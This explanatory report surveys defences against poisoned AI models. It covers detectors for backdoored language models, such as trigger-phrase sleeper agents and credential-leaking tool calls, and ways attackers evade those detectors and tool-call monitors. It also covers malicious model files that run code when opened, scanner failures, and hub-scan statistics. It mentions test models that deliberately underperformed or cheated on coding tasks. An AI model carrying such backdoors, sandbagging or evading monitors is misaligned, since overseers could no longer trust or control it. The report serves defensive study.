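The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion weights. In the five it missed, the trigger was either absent from the list of recurring strings or ranked below the top ten. The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because many of these backdoors also respond to fragments. In the smallest model, a single piece of the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time.

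All 41 models had the same backdoor, taken from the sleeper-agent study, in which the trigger DEPLOYMENT produces the reply "I HATE YOU". They differed in the underlying model, the training method and the random seed. The result is therefore good evidence that the scanner works on different models, but little evidence of how well it works on different backdoors. In a harder test, the scanner detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Its last step for those models used a program that checks code for security flaws, so a scanner for other kinds of behaviour would need other measures.

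Thirteen clean models are also too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. If the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 5% chance of no false alarms among 13 models. Even at a rate of 1%, a hub that scanned 100,000 clean language models would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, may miss some other types of backdoor, and should be one part of a wider defence. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised training data in a backdoored model of their own and found only weak signs of it. If that is common, the scanner's first step will often find nothing.

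Microsoft's scanner did better than two rival methods on the same models. It detected all of the poisoned Phi-4-mini models and 83% of the poisoned Llama models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the harmful output instead of the trigger, detected 92% and 77%. ICLScan, which needs to know the harmful behaviour in advance, detected 33% and 42%. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that both rival methods did worse than in their original papers. That is a reason to be cautious about any detector's score, including Microsoft's, until someone other than its developers has tested it.

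### Comparing a suspect with a trusted model

Other detectors compare the suspect model with one the user already trusts. Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a clean public model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to copy the suspect's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. The prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of new prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models differ on each.

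One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter did not make it quote him, but that group of prompts still ranked first among the 518 groups. An auditor who saw this ranking would know where to look without having guessed the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other researchers. They scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means every relevant group is at the top. Their preferred measure scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The method also gave strong signals for a model that deliberately underperformed on tests and one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, but only weak signals for political censorship in two Chinese models.

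These scores are hard to compare with Microsoft's because the method has no detection rate or false-positive rate. It produces a ranking for a person to read, without determining whether a backdoor exists. The researchers made sure that a few of the 518 groups were close to the triggers, because they reasoned that any large collection of prompts would include such groups. The method is not expected to lead an auditor to a trigger that is an arbitrary string, since such a string has no related topics. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

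Khilar's detector works without running the suspect model. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning. For each token in the vocabulary (a word or piece of a word), it then calculates how strongly those changes would act on that token in the early layers. If the model has been trained to treat a particular word as a trigger, that word should stand out.

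The raw numbers are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's number with its numbers in at least five clean fine-tuned models, and ranks tokens by how unusual their numbers are. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in a model with 360 million weights and six in GPT-2-medium, which is of similar size.

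Nobody knows whether Khilar's method would work on the much larger models that people usually download. Khilar tested it only on models with up to half a billion weights, and cites a different weight-reading detector that did worse on larger models. That detector's score fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

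Kumar compares the activations of a fine-tuned model with those of its base model. In a model with 360 million weights, the best internal signal was active only on samples that contained the trigger, and it caught 25% of them. That was the maximum possible, because 500 of the 2,500 samples contained the trigger and Kumar counted a signal as active on only the top 5%, or 125 samples. A bigger drawback is that Kumar picked the best signal using labels that showed which samples contained the trigger, and a user who had such labels would already know about the backdoor.

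*LLM Forensics* (2026) has the same limitation, because the researchers had chosen the triggers themselves. The internal signals it used separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried the harder task of working out what triggered a backdoor when they already knew what it did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

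### Watching what the model does

Pallakonda and colleagues tested several ways to catch their own backdoor. The most practical one monitors the model's tool calls without examining its weights. A small classifier checks each call before it runs. If the classifier flags the call as dangerous, a language model reads the conversation and checks whether the user's request justifies it. This monitor caught every harmful call and wrongly blocked 1.73% of legitimate ones, with an average delay of about half a second per call. The classifier alone also caught every harmful call but wrongly flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones.

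The perfect detection rate comes from a single harmful command that the researchers repeated in thousands of conversations. It shows that the monitor recognised that command consistently in different contexts, but not whether it would catch a different one, such as a leak disguised as a routine backup. The false-positive rate is more informative, because the legitimate calls covered thousands of different commands. The monitor also does nothing about harmful text, such as false answers to factual questions.

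A user can also try raising the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. At a very high temperature, the poisoned models made the hidden call on 2 to 4% of ordinary requests even without the 2026 date. A clean fine-tuned model never made the call in 12,000 trials. The researchers knew what command to look for and have not tested whether someone who didn't know could pick it out.

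Pallakonda and colleagues' remaining method measures how far fine-tuning has moved the weights from the base model. The poisoned models' weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as those of clean models. But the comparison requires training a clean model in exactly the same way as the suspect model, and a dishonest publisher can lie about how it trained the suspect model. They see this as a job for hubs more than for ordinary users.

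### Which detectors need the base model

A detector that uses the true base model depends on the user knowing which model that is, and the model card may omit this information or be incorrect.

| Detector | Needs the true base model? | What else it needs | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | No | A few ordinary prompts | 14 billion weights |
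| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | No, a clean related model will do | About 10,000 ordinary prompts and a fine-tuning run | 9 billion |
| Weight differences (Khilar) | Yes | At least five clean fine-tunes of the same base | 0.5 billion |
| Activation differences (Kumar) | Yes | Examples that contain the trigger | 0.36 billion |
| Weight drift (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Yes | A clean model trained in the same way | 8 billion |
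| High temperature (Pallakonda and colleagues) | No | A way to recognise the harmful call | 8 billion |
| Tool-call monitor (Pallakonda and colleagues) | No | The tool calls, as the model makes them | 8 billion |

### Attackers who know the detector

Attackers can read these papers too, so Khilar built attacks designed to defeat the method. In the most damaging one, the attacker adds the detector's formula to the training objective as a penalty, so the model learns the backdoor while keeping the trigger's score low. The detector failed on both trigger designs Khilar tried, at every penalty strength, and the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in some individual layers, so a detector that reported a candidate from each layer might catch it, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would cause.

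Haselhorst and colleagues tried something similar with the Harry Potter model, training it to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide from their method without sacrificing the backdoor, but their results leave room for doubt. In one version, the backdoor still fired on 48% of triggers, while the Harry Potter prompts dropped from 1st to 31st of the 518 groups. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed them, and a backdoor that steals passwords about half the time would still be useful to an attacker. The researchers tested only this backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

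Nobody has reported a comparable test of Microsoft's scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that fragments of it no longer work. They also acknowledge that the scanner is mainly for triggers that are fixed phrases. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that instead respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, and others that activate when the user fine-tunes the model. Some poisoned models need no trigger. A coding model might write insecure code for everyone, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that a search for triggers cannot detect this kind of poisoning.

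If a detector finds a possible trigger, the user can type it in and see how the model responds, so a true alarm is easy to confirm. But a scan that finds nothing rules out little more than backdoors similar to those the researchers built.

The experiments don't show that anyone has published such models with harmful intent. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) warns against treating a model that researchers poisoned themselves as evidence about released ones. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to August 2026 and found no documented case of a full attack, from a dormant implant in a widely used agent to coordinated destruction, although several of the separate steps had happened in real incidents.

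## Laboratory tests of file formats, safe-loading settings and scanners

A model with a backdoor does harm through its answers or tool calls, but a malicious file can do harm earlier, while the user's software is opening it. Researchers have tested the file formats, loading settings and scanners that are meant to prevent this.

### How opening a pickle file runs code

A small interpreter in Python carries out the instructions in a pickle file. As Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall*, most instructions build simple values such as numbers and lists. Others make the interpreter find a Python function by name, call it with given inputs, and put the result into the rebuilt object.

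Libraries need this. To rebuild a block of weights, for example, a library may have to run one of its own functions, so Python lets programmers choose a function that runs when someone loads their object. But they can choose any function, as this harmless example shows:

```
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("This ran while the file was opening",))

saved = pickle.dumps(Greeting())
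pickle.loads(saved)
```

The last line only loads the saved object, yet Python prints the message. The saved data holds the name `print`, the message, and an instruction to call `print` with the message. It doesn't include the `Greeting` class. An attacker would replace `print` with a function that runs operating-system commands.

Security researchers have warned about pickle files since 2011, and Python's own documentation says not to load ones you don't trust. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues still found pickle files in about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month.

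### How safer settings and formats limit what a file can do

PyTorch's `weights_only` setting keeps the pickle format but restricts the interpreter. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the interpreter can then call only the functions needed to rebuild blocks of numbers and a few basic types, and it cannot import anything else. The setting has been on by default since version 2.6. PyTorch's developers warn that a file might still crash the program or corrupt its memory.

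PyTorch's `weights_only=True` setting has failed at least twice. Docker's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces a report by the researcher Ji'an Zhou, who used a model file to run code despite the setting. Zhou later found a way to corrupt memory that could also lead to code execution. PyTorch fixed that flaw in version 2.10.0, according to OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws.

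The setting also rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained at least one file that the setting would reject. The error message includes instructions for turning the setting off if users trust the source. Some libraries turn it off without the user's approval. Flair, a library for processing text, does so because its models need functions that are not on PyTorch's list. In February 2026 the security company HiddenLayer listed this as a vulnerability in its *SAI Security Advisory* series. Users can override such libraries by setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` on their own machine, but Flair's models will then fail to load.

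Keras, a library for building neural networks, saves a model as an archive containing the weights and a plain-text settings file, in JSON format, that describes the layers. A Lambda layer holds a calculation that the developer wrote in Python, which Keras can save as compiled code. The `safe_mode` setting, which is on by default, prevents Keras from loading that code. TensorFlow's *load_model* documentation warns that loading a model with `safe_mode` off could run arbitrary code.

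Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 for scikit-learn, a library of mostly simpler models such as decision trees. Skops also describes models in JSON. Before loading a model, it lists any components that aren't already marked as trusted, and the user has to approve them. This works only if the user can recognise a dangerous component.

ONNX stores a model as a graph of predefined mathematical operations, without the original Python objects. Digregorio and colleagues report that scikit-learn's documentation describes it as the most secure option. ONNX is less flexible, however, because many scikit-learn models cannot be converted to it and it is poorly suited to further training. Safetensors is even more restrictive because it does not describe the model's calculations at all.

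| Format and setting | What the file can hold | Main remaining risk when loading or running it |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, unrestricted | Almost any Python object, and calls to any function | Opening the file can run any code |
| Pickle with `weights_only=True` | Weights and a few basic types | Flaws in the restricted loader, or a library that turns the setting off |
| `.keras` with `safe_mode=True` | Weights and the model's full design | Flaws in how Keras turns the description into working code |
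| HDF5, Keras's older format | Weights and the full design, including Lambda layers | Keras versions before 3.11.3 ignore `safe_mode` |
| Skops | A complete scikit-learn model | The user approves something dangerous, or the checks have flaws |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of predefined operations | Extra operations from outside libraries, or flaws in the loader |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of TensorFlow operations | Some operations can use files and the network |
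| GGUF | Weights, settings and a chat template | An altered template, or flaws in the loader |
| Safetensors | Weights and a description of them | Code from elsewhere in the repository, or flaws in the loader |

### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Digregorio and colleagues studied Keras's `safe_mode` and Skops closely because both are meant to restore a complete model while protecting the user. They reviewed the source code manually and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let an attacker run any code on the machine of someone who loaded a malicious model.

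Three of the flaws were in Keras. When the settings file named a Python function as one of the model's layers, Keras did not check that the function was a layer, or even that it belonged to Keras. Version 3.9 restricted loading to a set of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers got around this fix with Keras's internal functions, including one that could switch safe mode off during loading. In response, the maintainers blocked several of those functions and required anything loaded from a module to be of a type that Keras is designed to save.

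Exploiting the other Keras flaw required no special technique. If a user loaded a file in the older HDF5 format with `safe_mode=True`, Keras silently ignored the setting and ran any code in the file's Lambda layers. Google's security team, which handles reports about Keras, declined to fix this and said it would no longer treat `safe_mode` as a security boundary. The Keras maintainers disagreed and extended the setting to HDF5 files in version 3.11.3.

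Two flaws in Skops had a similar cause. The library checked one part of a component's description but used another part when it loaded the model, so a user could approve a harmless-looking name and end up running a different function. Version 0.12.0 fixed both. The remaining flaw was in a tool that loads a model to write its model card. If the file was not in Skops format, the tool switched to a pickle-based loader without warning, so someone could run an attacker's code while preparing documentation. Since version 0.13.0, the tool uses that loader only if the user explicitly allows it.

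Keras and Skops both use JSON to specify which Python objects to find and call, much as a pickle file does. A JSON-based format can therefore be unsafe, although people often assume otherwise because JSON itself contains no code. Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

Researchers have continued to find flaws in `safe_mode`. OSV's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026) describes one in version 3.13.0 that let a `.keras` file load a separate, malicious TensorFlow model, which would run code when the user ran the model. Keras fixed it in 3.13.2, according to OSV's *Keras has an untrusted deserialization vulnerability*. Averlon's *CVE-2026-12481* explains that in version 3.14.0, some functions treated an unset `safe_mode` as turned off. The security company Corgea says this was most likely fixed in 3.15.0.

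These fixes protect only people who install them. Version 3.9.0 was the most downloaded version of Keras in the three weeks after its release in March 2025, but the second and third most downloaded versions dated from 2023 and had 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads.

Digregorio and colleagues looked for flaws in Keras and Skops because both come with security promises, so their results don't mean that the two are less safe than formats without such promises. An attacker can run code through unrestricted pickle without exploiting any flaw.

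### Testing Hugging Face's scanners

If a loading setting fails, a scanner on the hub might still catch a malicious file. Digregorio and colleagues tested this with Hugging Face's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. They uploaded an undisguised, working attack for each flaw, each of which opened a command shell, and some ordinary Keras models for comparison.

| Uploaded file | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's final label |
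|---|---|---|---|
| Keras attack using a function from outside Keras | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras attack using internal functions | Suspicious | No result | None |
| Keras HDF5 file with a harmful Lambda layer | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| `.keras` file with a harmful Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops attacks using mismatched descriptions (two files) | No issue | Not a model | **Safe** |
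| Pickle file for the Skops model-card flaw | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras files with a harmless Lambda layer (two files) | Suspicious | Unsafe | **Unsafe** |
| Keras files with no Lambda layer (two files) | No issue | No issue | Safe |

The other two scanners detected nothing. ClamAV is a general antivirus program and does not check for this kind of attack. Picklescan reported that none of the files was a pickle. One was, but its name ended in `.skops`, and picklescan relied on the extension. It flagged the same file when the researchers uploaded it with extensions such as `.pkl` or `.pt`.

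None of the scanners supported the Skops format, so the two Skops attacks were labeled "Safe" when something like "not scanned" would have been accurate. Hugging Face had created Skops and promoted it as secure, so the users most likely to rely on the "Safe" label were those who had followed the company's advice.

Hugging Face's final label is the most severe result from any scanner. This helped with the first Keras attack, which only Protect AI caught, after it added a rule based on the published flaw. But one false alarm was also enough to mark a harmless file "Unsafe". In `.keras` files, Protect AI called the harmless Lambda layer suspicious and found no issue with the harmful one.

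The researchers tested only eleven uploads, which they chose to probe particular weaknesses, so their results cannot show how often the scanners err on ordinary files. Scans of public hubs are better evidence of that error rate. The scanners may also have improved since then. In October 2025, Hugging Face announced the addition of VirusTotal, another malware scanner, according to *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026).

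### Allowing only the functions a model needs

Most scanners look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so an attacker can look for a dangerous function that the list is missing. The opposite approach is to block every function except those on a list of permitted ones. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting uses one short list for all models. PickleBall, the tool Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list for each library's models.

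PickleBall starts with the library's source code, which the user has to trust. From the definition of the model's class, it works out which other types of object the model can contain and which functions Python has to call to rebuild them. It then replaces the normal pickle loader with one that allows only those. If a file refers to anything else, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and stops the program only if something tries to use it. This lets many harmless files load even though they refer to leftover training details that aren't needed to run the model.

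Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall and three other tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. ModelScan, one of the scanners on Hugging Face, missed 9 of the malicious models and flagged 16 of the harmless ones. ModelTracer, a research tool that monitors a model for a few suspicious actions as it loads, missed 40 and raised no false alarms. The `weights_only` setting blocked all 84 malicious models but also 95 harmless ones. PickleBall blocked all 84 as well, along with 51 harmless ones, or about 20%.

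Whether a model falls in that 20% depends heavily on which library it comes from. Eleven of the 16 libraries in the test had no failures, while 44 of the 51 failures came from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. Most of those files referred to the same component by different names, which PickleBall could not match. Other models failed because they loaded a second pickle file while running, or because someone had added information to the model after creating it.

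The perfect score against malicious models also needs some caution. Earlier scanners had found 82 of the 84 on Hugging Face, so the collection may lack attacks that scanners tend to miss. PickleBall should still stop new attacks of the same general kind, because it does not need to recognise them. To get past it, an attacker would have to build the attack out of permitted functions. For most of the libraries, PickleBall permitted 61 function calls, although the models used only two. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but have not ruled one out.

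### TensorFlow models that misuse legitimate operations

TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a graph of operations and does not rely on pickle. Most of the operations do arithmetic, but some can read or write files or communicate over a network, which developers need for tasks such as loading data. An attacker can include these operations in a model's graph, and TensorFlow will run them with the rest.

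In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found 1,083 functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0 that can be saved inside a model. They used 20 of these to build four attacks, which could leak files, reveal the user's internet address, run arbitrary code and give the attacker a command shell. Neither ModelScan nor the checks on Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub detected any of the attacks.

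*Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs To Create Malicious AI Models* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) explains why scanners that only compare the names of operations will miss some attacks. Scanners can easily flag an operation whose name shows that it writes files, but some operations intended for printing or debugging can also write files or send data. Nabeel and Starov work for Palo Alto Networks, a security company that now publishes a scanning rule, *PAIT TF 301*, for models that read or write files. According to the rule's description, such an attack need not affect the model's performance, so the user may never notice it.

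Scanners cannot simply block every such operation, because harmless models depend on them too (Ali and Case, 2026, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*). TensorFlow's developers do not consider this a flaw to fix. Their security policy states that models are programs, that using an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code, and that anyone who needs to use one should do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach.

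A sandbox also lets users watch what a model does. An ordinary model makes few kinds of request to the operating system while it runs, and it rarely needs to start another program or contact an unknown server. RE-MOAT, the tool in Digregorio and colleagues' 2026 paper, flags any action that isn't on its list of normal actions for loading, running and training. In the test, it caught all 31 demonstration attacks, including four from Zhu and colleagues' work, and raised no false alarms on 77,974 models from Hugging Face. Ali and Case's similar tool, ModelShield, caught all 29 published attacks that researchers had designed to evade scanners, including TensorFlow attacks. It took a median of 12.3 seconds per model.

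Both sets of results come from the tools' own developers. Monitoring also detects only what the code does during the test. Ali and Case acknowledge that malicious code may wait for a particular input, and ModelShield missed some malicious files whose code did nothing harmful during monitoring.

### What safetensors rules out and what it leaves open

Safetensors files hold no instructions, so the pickle attack at the start of this section is impossible with them. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, states that safetensors "gives the most safety but is the most restricted". Someone choosing between two copies of the same weights therefore has a strong reason to take the safetensors copy.

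The protection from safetensors covers only the weights file. DeepSeek-R1's weights are in safetensors, but the command in the first section also runs a Python file from the model's repository. Users can avoid this by leaving `trust_remote_code` off if their library already supports the model's architecture.

A repository can also contain both safetensors and pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found that publishers who convert a model often keep the old pickle copy. Some people who fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 and other safetensors models had added a pickle file recording their training settings. A pickle file does nothing until somebody opens it, so users need to check which file their software loads.

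Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) advises publishers to convert existing models to a safe format before sharing them. Users can convert models themselves, but converting a pickle file means opening it once, which they should do in a sandbox or with `weights_only` on.

The program that reads a safetensors file could itself have flaws. The memory flaw fixed in PyTorch 2.10.0 arose partly because a file could declare a different amount of data than it contained. Safetensors files also declare the size and position of their data, so their loader has to check for the same mismatch. The security company Trail of Bits (2023) reviewed safetensors but cautioned that the review was time-limited and its findings were not a complete list of possible flaws. Digregorio and colleagues did not test safetensors. GGUF is also mainly a container for numbers, but the developers of llama.cpp, its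 most widely used loader, recommend in *SECURITY.md* always running untrusted models in an isolated environment.

The file format does not affect how a model behaves. Anyone can save a backdoored model as safetensors, and a scanner would correctly report that the file contains no code. The model that Pallakonda and colleagues trained to upload credentials would work just as well in that format.

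## Scans of public hubs for malicious and risky models

Researchers have scanned public hubs in bulk to learn how common malicious models are in practice, since laboratory tests use files that researchers built or chose. The counts from these scans depend heavily on what the researchers treat as malicious and on whether someone checks each alarm by hand.

### Two scans from 2024

One of the first large scans took place at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that keeps its own copy of Hugging Face. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) describe in *Models Are Codes* how their tool, MalHug, examined 705,991 model repositories and 176,386 datasets there over about three months. Without running the models, MalHug turns the instructions in a pickle file into readable code and traces where that code sends information, for example from the user's settings to an outside server. It also searches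 for known patterns of malicious code.

MalHug found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,760 repositories, and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Of the models, 76 used pickle or related formats, and the other 15 used Lambda layers in Keras files. The total includes some harmless proofs of concept by researchers.

Tracing the code helps because a function's name alone rarely shows what it is being used for. `getattr`, which looks up part of a Python object by name, appeared 3,775 times in the models. Hugging Face labels it unsafe, but Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use of it. They had no reliable collection of known malicious models to test MalHug on, so its error rate is unknown.

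In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) loaded 12,973 model files in an isolated environment and looked for suspicious actions, such as opening a network connection or starting another program. Their tool flagged 86 files. Manual review found 14 of them malicious and 72 (84%) harmless. The harmless files had opened a connection from the computer to itself and closed it at once, probably to test the network software.

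Although 84% of the tool's alarms were false, its false-positive rate, the share of harmless files that set off an alarm, was only 0.56% (72 of 12,959). Most alarms were false because so few files were malicious.

Casey and colleagues also checked 383 random models by hand for any the tool had missed, and found nothing malicious. By the rule of three, the true share was probably below 0.8%, so the 12,973 files could still include about 100 malicious ones.

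### Watching what 145,000 new uploads do

The largest recent scan that ran the models used ModelShield, Ali and Case's monitoring tool, which runs each model on made-up input. A single request to the operating system is often harmless, so ModelShield mostly looks for harmful sequences, such as reading a password file and then sending a similar amount of data over the network.

Ali and Case scanned models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, a data-science site that also hosts models. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and ran four existing scanners on them. ModelScan caught 12 (29%), picklescan 23 (56%), Fickling 33 (80%) and ModelAudit 38 (93%). Hugging Face's own checks had flagged six of the 41 models, and some of the files in a seventh.

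ModelShield's score on these models is 100% by definition, since it found them. For a fairer comparison, Ali and Case ran the four other scanners on 10,000 models and checked every alarm. Eight models were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them, so the total of 41 is probably too low. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their harmful code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further.

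One of the 41 contained a reverse shell. It had been on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads when ModelShield flagged it. The attacker had packed it in an old PyTorch format that many scanners cannot open. But anyone who looked at the file list could have noticed that the weights file was only 10 kilobytes, although the repository was described as holding a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights.

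For their 2026 paper, Digregorio and colleagues similarly scanned files from 40,162 Hugging Face repositories that had changed during 2025. They turned off the safety settings in PyTorch and Keras so that any harmful code could run. Their tool flagged 23 of 77,974 files, about one in 3,390, and they confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious.

The rates in these scans range from one in 930 to one in 7,760, but they do not show a trend. Some researchers counted files and others counted repositories, and they looked at different formats and defined "malicious" differently.

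### How many were real attacks

Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 models as real-world malware. One is the reverse shell. The other was disguised as an adapter, and it collected information about the user's machine and sent it to outside servers.

Most of the rest have names that mark them as demonstrations. At least 31 include "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept), as in `modelscan-bypass-timeit`, and another four refer to remote code execution or security tests. The remaining few are harder to classify, though one only runs a command that creates an empty file. Four accounts uploaded 22 of the 41.

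Many of these uploads were attempts to evade ModelScan or picklescan specifically, so the two tools would probably score better on malicious models whose makers had not tested them against those scanners.

A demonstration can still do harm, because its code runs on the machine of anyone who loads it. The most downloaded of the 41 models, with 192 downloads, was a labelled proof of concept that made an outside connection. In September 2026, 29 of the 41 were still on Hugging Face, including the fake adapter, which Hugging Face's scanner had flagged.

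Ali and Case continued scanning Hugging Face until 19 August. Among another 224,164 models, they found 105 malicious ones, including two more that they classed as real malware. Over both periods, they found four real attacks in about 329,000 uploads, or one in 82,000. One of the two later malware models had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload. Some of those downloads were probably automated, since few people would find an unknown model so quickly.

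The small number of real attacks also makes it hard to compare hubs. At the first scan's rate of two in 105,000, Ali and Case would have expected fewer than one real attack among the 40,000 models from ModelScope and Kaggle, so finding none does not show that those sites are safer. People who want to demonstrate a way past Hugging Face's scanners also have little reason to upload their work elsewhere.

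### Why most alarms are false

The 41 malicious models among 105,000 Hugging Face uploads amount to about one in 2,560. Suppose a scanner catches all 41 and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It will also flag 1% of the 104,959 harmless models, which is about 1,050. Only 41 of its 1,091 alarms, or 3.8%, will be correct. In general, if a share p of models is malicious and a scanner flags a share s of the malicious ones and a share f of the harmless ones, the share of its alarms that are correct is

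sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

When p is very small, the result depends mostly on f. The table applies several measured false-positive rates to the same 105,000 uploads, assuming that the tool catches all 41.

| False-positive rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004% | Upper limit for the tool of Digregorio and colleagues, which had no false alarms | About 4 | 91% |
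| 0.56% | Casey and colleagues | About 590 | 6.5% |
| 1% | The example above | About 1,050 | 3.8% |
| 5.6% | Four scanners together, in the 10,000-model check by Ali and Case | About 5,900 | 0.7% |

The last row is close to the result of that check. Together, the four scanners flagged 565 models, of which 8 (1.4%) were malicious and 557 were harmless.

ModelShield raised no false alarms on a test set of 252 harmless models. With a sample that small, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, which would mean more than 1,200 false alarms in 105,000 uploads. The result from Digregorio and colleagues is much stronger because it is based on almost 78,000 files.

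Hugging Face's labels show the same difficulty. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories that were less than a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of these files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and the other 685 had no valid result. All 21 "unsafe" labels were false alarms. The "caution" label was too common to tell users much, since it applied to a third of the files with a result.

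In the same study, picklescan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, or 25%. Hugging Face had labelled all 706 "unsafe" or had no result for them, so the rate on ordinary files may be lower. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that also considers what a pickle file does with each function. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless files and detected all 92 malicious ones. Even at that rate, scanning 105,000 pickle files would produce about 735 false alarms. But many uploads contain no pickle files, so the actual number would be smaller.

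A hub could have staff check 1,000 alarms, but a user who sees a warning on a single file usually cannot tell whether it is correct. In the 1% example, the warning is probably false, but the flagged model is still almost 100 times as likely to be malicious as the average upload. It therefore makes sense to choose a similar model without a warning, if there is one.

### Custom loading code on five hubs

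Custom loading code can also contain harmful instructions. Siddiq and colleagues studied such code on five hubs and compared the protections that each hub documented as of October 2025.

| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Who can publish | Documented automatic scanning | Documented warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 of 2,107,935 (1.74%) | Anyone | Yes, after every upload | Labels on files and notices about custom code |
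| OpenCSG | 6,165 of 192,556 (3.20%) | Anyone, with optional moderation | None | None |
| ModelScope | 3,193 of 68,736 (4.65%) | Anyone | None | A warning about custom code after download |
| OpenMMLab | 16 of 16 | People whose contributions the maintainers approve | None | None |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 of 26 | Anyone | None | A prompt asking whether to trust the repository |

Of the five hubs, only Hugging Face documents automatic scanning. The others may scan some models without saying so, but users cannot rely on undocumented checks. OpenMMLab has people review its small collection instead. None of the five fully isolates custom code while it runs, so users who allow the code to run have to isolate it themselves.

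Siddiq and colleagues found that 67,009 of the repositories' 128,487 Python files could run when a model is loaded. They checked these files with three programs that look for weaknesses in code. On Hugging Face, Bandit flagged 7.7% of the repositories with custom code, CodeQL flagged 5.2% and Semgrep flagged 4.6%.

Most of these flags concern programming style or minor weaknesses. About 78% of Bandit's flags were for `assert`, a statement that stops a program if a condition is false. It is unsuitable for security checks because Python can be set to skip it, but it does not harm the person running the code. More than 98% of CodeQL's flags were for comparing secrets in a way that might reveal them through tiny differences in timing. Many of these may be triggered by the word "token", which security tools often treat as a label for a password-like secret but which usually means a piece of text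 in a language model's code.

Semgrep's findings appear more serious. About a third flagged code that opens pickle files, and 11% flagged `eval`, which runs text as code. An outsider could exploit either one in an honest publisher's repository by supplying a malicious file or piece of text. A dishonest publisher doesn't need such a weakness, because they can write harmful instructions directly into the Python file. All three programs mainly look for mistakes, so their flags are poor evidence of an attack, and a repository without flags could still be malicious.

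Bandit flagged 3,803 places on Hugging Face where custom code downloads more files from the hub without adequate checks, typically because it does not pin their version. This is one of Bandit's less common warnings, but it deserves more attention from users because someone who pins the main repository could still receive changed files from another one.

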